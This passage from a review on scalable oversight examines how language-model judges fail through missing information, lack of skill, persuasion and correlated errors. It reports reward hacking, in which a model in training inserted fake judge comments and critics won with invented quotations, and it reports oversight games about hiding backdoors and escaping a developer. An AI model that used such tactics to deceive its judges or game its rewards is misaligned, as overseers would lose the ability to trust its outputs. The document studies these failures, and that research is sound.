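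Models trained to answer without writing down their steps could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. So a four-layer model that wrote down its steps could follow more rotations than an eight-layer model that did not.

He and colleagues also tested open models that already reason in writing. Given the same puzzle in words, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time with four rotations and 29% with eight. Without its reasoning, it was right at most 3% of the time. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, the accuracy of four open models fell by 52 to 60 percentage points when filler replaced their reasoning.

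This affects judges that score another model's reasoning in one pass, without writing anything first. According to He and colleagues, such a judge can check a chain of thought only if each step follows easily from the question and a few earlier steps. In the rotation puzzle, it can check every step at the same time, because each orientation depends only on the one before it and the next rotation. If the chain skips from the third orientation to the ninetieth, the judge has to work through the skipped rotations itself, which takes more layers than it has.

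He and colleagues add that if a model gives only its final answer, a one-pass judge that can verify the answer could also have found it. This is true when there are few possible answers, as with 60 orientations, because a slightly larger network could check them all at once. As far as anyone knows, it isn't true in general. A shallow circuit can check a proposed factor of a large number by multiplication, but nobody knows of a shallow circuit that can find one.

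The theorems show what a model can compute with some choice of weights, but training may not find those weights. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) reviews many experiments in which accuracy dropped sharply on problems longer than those in training, even when the models wrote out their reasoning. A long chain of thought lets a judge compute more, but the judge may still make a mistake at any step.

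A judge's power therefore depends on how much reasoning it can do before answering, as well as on its weights. The same model may be a weak judge if it has to answer immediately and a much stronger one if it can write 10,000 tokens first. If the two versions disagree about a long calculation, the longer reasoning is usually more reliable, although both versions read the same language. Each version still gets the sentence about its own answer wrong. The version with more time can predict the other's answer by working through the same computation, and the version with less time can read the other's answer.

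## Experiments with language-model judges

In nearly all experiments with language-model judges, the judge and the system it judges use the same language, whether English, mathematical notation or program code. The judges still make many mistakes, but on ordinary questions rather than on the sentence about the judge's own answer that every fixed judge gets wrong. Researchers have found four main causes of these mistakes: missing information, lack of skill, persuasion, and errors that the judge shares with the system.

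### Missing information

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) put the judge at a disadvantage by withholding a text that the debaters could read. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a science-fiction story, typically about 7,000 tokens long, and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge, either a person or a language model, saw only the question, the two answers and the debate. For comparison, some judges got no help, and others questioned a single "consultant", a model that had read the story but had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

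| Help for the judge | Model judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| none | 48% | 60% |
| consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time. So for model judges, debate closed about three fifths of the accuracy gap between guessing and reading the story. Debate helped partly by giving judges evidence, since the debaters could quote the story and software marked genuine quotations.

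These judges understood the questions and answers. They needed to see the story or have someone quote the relevant part, and a more expressive language would not have given them either.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with judges weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to defend. But such a consultant is easy to beat because it argues for a wrong answer half the time. A judge answering alone is harder to beat. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review the evidence and report that debate did not consistently do better than the judge alone when nothing was hidden from the judge.

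### Lack of skill

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a judge that can see everything. One model solved each problem and argued for its solution. In the debate condition, a second copy of that model, the critic, also said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test.

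The table shows how often each model solves the problems alone and how much the critic improved the judge's score. The score (macro-F1) weights the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Task | Debaters (solve alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Effect of the critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
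| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

The two small effects are indistinguishable from zero. The gain for the largest Qwen model and its judge fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

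The difference in ability between judge and debater doesn't explain the pattern. On the programming tasks, debate helped with a gap of about 9 percentage points but not with gaps of 9 and 13. Elasky and colleagues found that the results fit two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at this. Once a critic had spoken, these judges also checked the solution much less often and treated the objection as testimony. There were only five pairs, and both conditions failed in the same two, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

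Where debate worked, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions and rejected hardly any more of the correct ones. A good critic would point to an input on which the program gives the wrong output. The judge could already state that such an input might exist, and could check one it was given, but it lacked the skill to find one alone. A richer language wouldn't have helped it find one.

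A judge with little skill may also do better if the two models cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a method in which two models that disagree work through their differences step by step instead of attacking each other. When the models were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest judge did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The stronger judges could probably learn from the conflict. However, this comparison used only one pair of models.

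### Wider gaps in ability

Engels estimated how the chance of successful oversight changes as the system gets further ahead of its overseer. The method borrows Elo ratings from chess. Each model gets one rating for its skill as an overseer in a particular game and another for its skill at evading oversight. If the overseer's rating is $E_O$ and the system's is $E_S$, the overseer wins with probability

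$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_S - E_O)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning, and an overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. Engels then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, measured by their Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard.

The experiments used four games. In one, a judge decides which side of a debate is right. In another, a model looks for a backdoor that another model has hidden in a program. The third is the party game Mafia, in which villagers try to identify a killer among them. The last is a role-play in which a monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping its developer.

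For a system 400 points ahead of the overseer in general ability, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the role-play. These rates fall further as the system gets stronger. A judge who picked a side at random in the debate would be right half the time, so the debate figure is only slightly better than chance.

These estimates allow for nested oversight, where each newly trusted model becomes the next overseer. Adding steps makes the gap at each step smaller, but every step has to succeed, so it can help or hurt. Suppose each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's skill on either side of the game, and the system is 400 points ahead of its first overseer. If models of equal ability are evenly matched, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed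 only 6% of the time.

If the game favours overseers by 400 points, a single step has a 50% chance of success. With two steps, each has a 76% chance, or 58% together, but a third step lowers the overall chance to 56%. Adding intermediate overseers therefore helps when the task is easier for the overseer than for the system, but only up to a certain number.

The games differed in who benefited from greater ability. In debates about questions from the TruthfulQA test, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. On another set of questions, BoolQ, ability made little difference to either side. In the backdoor game, ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. Stronger attackers' backdoors were more likely to work, but no harder to detect. Both sides read the same Python code, so the language caused none of these differences.

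### Persuasion

A judge with enough information and skill to reach the right answer may still accept a bad argument for the wrong one. Khan and colleagues tested this by having each model write several arguments and using the one that another model rated most persuasive. Judges of debates became more accurate, because greater persuasiveness helped the debater with the correct answer more than the opponent. Judges who heard a single consultant became less accurate, with no opponent to rebut a persuasive consultant who defended the wrong answer.

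Debate can also help people who start with the wrong belief. Carro and colleagues chose ten subjects in science and technology that most people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated a pair of claims about one subject, and human judges picked a claim before and after reading the debate. Roughly half of the judges began with a false general belief about the subject. Their overall accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas a single consultant made no significant difference.

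That is a real improvement, but these judges were still not much better than chance. Weighted votes by groups of people did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

As judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% accuracy after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this drop could be due to chance. The study's title contrasts humans with weaker models, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the models started at about 85% accuracy, so they had far fewer wrong answers to correct than the humans and more right answers to lose.

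Carro and colleagues also let panels of judges discuss their verdicts. In panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than they gave up an incorrect one, even though those with the correct answer had reported more confidence beforehand. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed.

Persuasion becomes more dangerous when developers train a system to win the judge's approval. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied this with competition-style maths problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge model's verdicts are the reward. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the problems itself and did not change during training. The system in training was a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which soon overtook the judge.

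Without an opponent, the system learned to exploit the judge. It inserted fake comments from the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The system's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while its rewards kept rising.

With a critic trained to find fault with each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference. The more important benefit is probably that accuracy didn't collapse afterwards, because in real use developers would have no true answers for deciding when to stop training.

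Kenton and colleagues also had to restrict the critic. In early runs it wrote ever longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored longer ones. They therefore limited critiques to 150 words, which also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. They think a critic will exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. They also describe a concurrent experiment, with a smaller model and easier problems, in which the system became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

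In another experiment, they used the true answers to train a model to classify solutions as correct or incorrect, and it learned to do this well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. A critic can therefore be able to tell whether a solution is correct and share a language with the judge, but still be unable to convince it.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to fifty words. The critic then mostly invented quotations or falsely claimed that the system had misread the problem, and it easily swayed the judge. Letting the system reply to the critic raised accuracy nearly to the level that the stronger judge reached with a single critique. The reply made no difference when the judge could reason normally. The weakened judge was the same model and used the same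 language, but had less opportunity to check what it read.

The evidence on further rounds of criticism is mixed. Elasky and colleagues found that removing the replies from their debates made no measurable difference. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes that judging a critique of a critique is easier than judging the critique itself. In its experiments with people, higher-order critiques led to more accurate evaluations for similar effort. These critiques may help by pointing to the step that matters, which is most useful to a judge who wouldn't have found it alone.

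Making the judge more expressive would not protect it from the tricks in these experiments. It could already express "The critic made up this quotation" in simple English, and it could have checked the quotation against the solution it was reading.

### Mistakes that judges share with the systems they judge

A second judge is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. To measure how alike two models' mistakes are, one first has to allow for agreement by chance. Suppose two models each get 90% of questions right, independently of each other. They will both be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. A standard measure compares the observed match rate $c_{\text{obs}}$ with this expected rate $c_{\text{exp}}$:

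$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

If the two results actually match on 91% of questions, k is 0.5, halfway between independence and perfect overlap.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to account for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is. They then had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions from the MMLU-Pro test, without showing the judges the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The average correlation between marks and similarity was 0.84.

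Part of the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks it receives arises because better models both resemble a good judge more closely and deserve better marks. But after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

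Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so the problem may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern, and also found that mistakes overlap more between models that share a developer or base architecture.

A panel of judges therefore provides less evidence than its size suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. A standard formula converts a panel of n judges with average correlation r into an equivalent number of independent ones:

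$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

If the correlation stayed at 0.21, even a panel of thousands of judges would provide less information than five independent ones. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons between systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

Using a different kind of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, at grading work against a list of criteria. Both kinds went wrong in the same places, and so did more expensive versions. The maker of one decision model warns that it may read negation and the scope of a phrase too literally. The language models repeated nearly all of that model's confident errors, even when told to attend to both. Logicians would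 regard negation and scope as basic parts of a language's expressive power, and the judges made these mistakes despite having the words for them.

Earlier studies cited by Goel and colleagues found that model judges favour their own output. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six recent models tested on these tasks met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. A model that favours its own output could easily overlook such shortcomings when reviewing its own work.

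More verdicts from the same judge don't reveal its biases. Suppose a judge prefers the longer of two answers 70% of the time. The longer answers may really be better, or the judge may be biased towards length, and the verdicts would be the same either way. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) proves that comparisons alone contain no information about how much of such a preference comes from quality and how much from bias. A few examples with trusted labels can separate the two. Among fifteen judges, the bias towards length was strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones.

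Giving ten judges richer languages wouldn't make their errors more independent if they had all learned the same misconceptions in training. Developers need judges that make different errors, or trusted labels that reveal the shared ones.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Trusted labels are expensive, so developers want to use as few as possible. In one method, a model judge marks a very large number of answers, and people mark a small sample of the same kind. Developers use the sample to estimate the judge's average error, then subtract it from the judge's overall result.

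Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on what such corrections can achieve. Let s be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if not, let $\tilde{s}$ be 1 if the judge approves it and 0 if not, and let ρ be the correlation between the two. With n human labels and any number of verdicts from the judge, the best unbiased estimate is at most as precise as one from

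$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

human labels without a judge. Dorner and colleagues then show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the system's answers are. The judge can then at best double the value of each human label.

Suppose a system answers 90% of questions correctly, and a developer would need 1,000 human labels to measure this accuracy precisely enough. The table compares three judges, each of which also judges 90% of the answers correctly. The first two columns of figures are for a typical batch of 900 correct and 100 incorrect answers.

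| Judge | Correct answers approved | Incorrect answers rejected | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 900 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Catches half the mistakes | 850 | 50 | 802 |
| Catches every mistake | 800 | 100 | 556 |

The first judge is right 90% of the time but tells the developer nothing. For the second, the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{0.85 - 0.9 \times 0.9}{0.9 \times 0.1} \approx 0.44$$

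so ρ² is about 0.20 and the judge saves a fifth of the labels. The third judge is the best possible one with 90% accuracy, and it still leaves people with more than half of the work. The saving gets close to half only when the system and the judge are both nearly always right.

Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on two standard tests, MMLU and MT-Bench. The gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B.

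A judge weaker than the systems it compares can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and scores each system by how often it agrees with the judge's answers. System A gets the same 80 right and 10 more, while system B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. With only two possible answers, a system that is wrong when the judge is wrong agrees with the judge, so A agrees on 90 questions and B on only 85. B is more accurate but ranks lower, because the judge marks it wrong on the 15 questions where it corrects the judge's mistakes.

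The theorem depends only on which answers the judge approves. Two judges with the same verdicts save the same number of labels, even if one reasons in arithmetic and the other in set theory. A judge can save more labels if it makes fewer mistakes than the system. If it makes only a tenth as many, the limit on savings rises from a factor of two to a factor of twenty. A judge can be this accurate when judging an answer is much easier than producing it, as when a kernel checks a proof.

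### Questions with known answers

Researchers can measure how often a judge is right only if they know the right answers, so they use stories with agreed answers, programs with test cases and maths problems with solutions. Scalable oversight is meant for questions that nobody can settle this way, such as whether a long piece of research is sound. On such questions, the honest side may have nothing as convincing as a failing test case or a genuine quotation to show the judge. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive or flattering arguments when there is no objective answer.

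The remedies for biased and correlated judges all rely on a sample of trusted labels. If developers take the sample from questions people can answer, they have to assume that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on questions people can't answer. None of these experiments tests that assumption.

The judges and systems in most of these studies are also more alike than a person and a much more capable AI system would be. Khan and colleagues' judges differed from the debaters mainly in what they had read, and Kenton and colleagues' two models came from the same family. A system far more capable than its judge might find ways to mislead the judge that no current model has tried. Most of the studies also tested models without training them against the judge, and the maths experiment shows how much such training can change the result.

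Finally, no study gave one judge a more expressive language than another while keeping their information, skill and computing time the same. The judges could already state every claim they got wrong, so the experiments show that judges fail for reasons other than limited expressive power, but they don't directly measure how much extra expressive power would help. A direct test would need a system that uses a concept its judge cannot express, and would compare teaching the judge that concept with giving it more evidence or more time.
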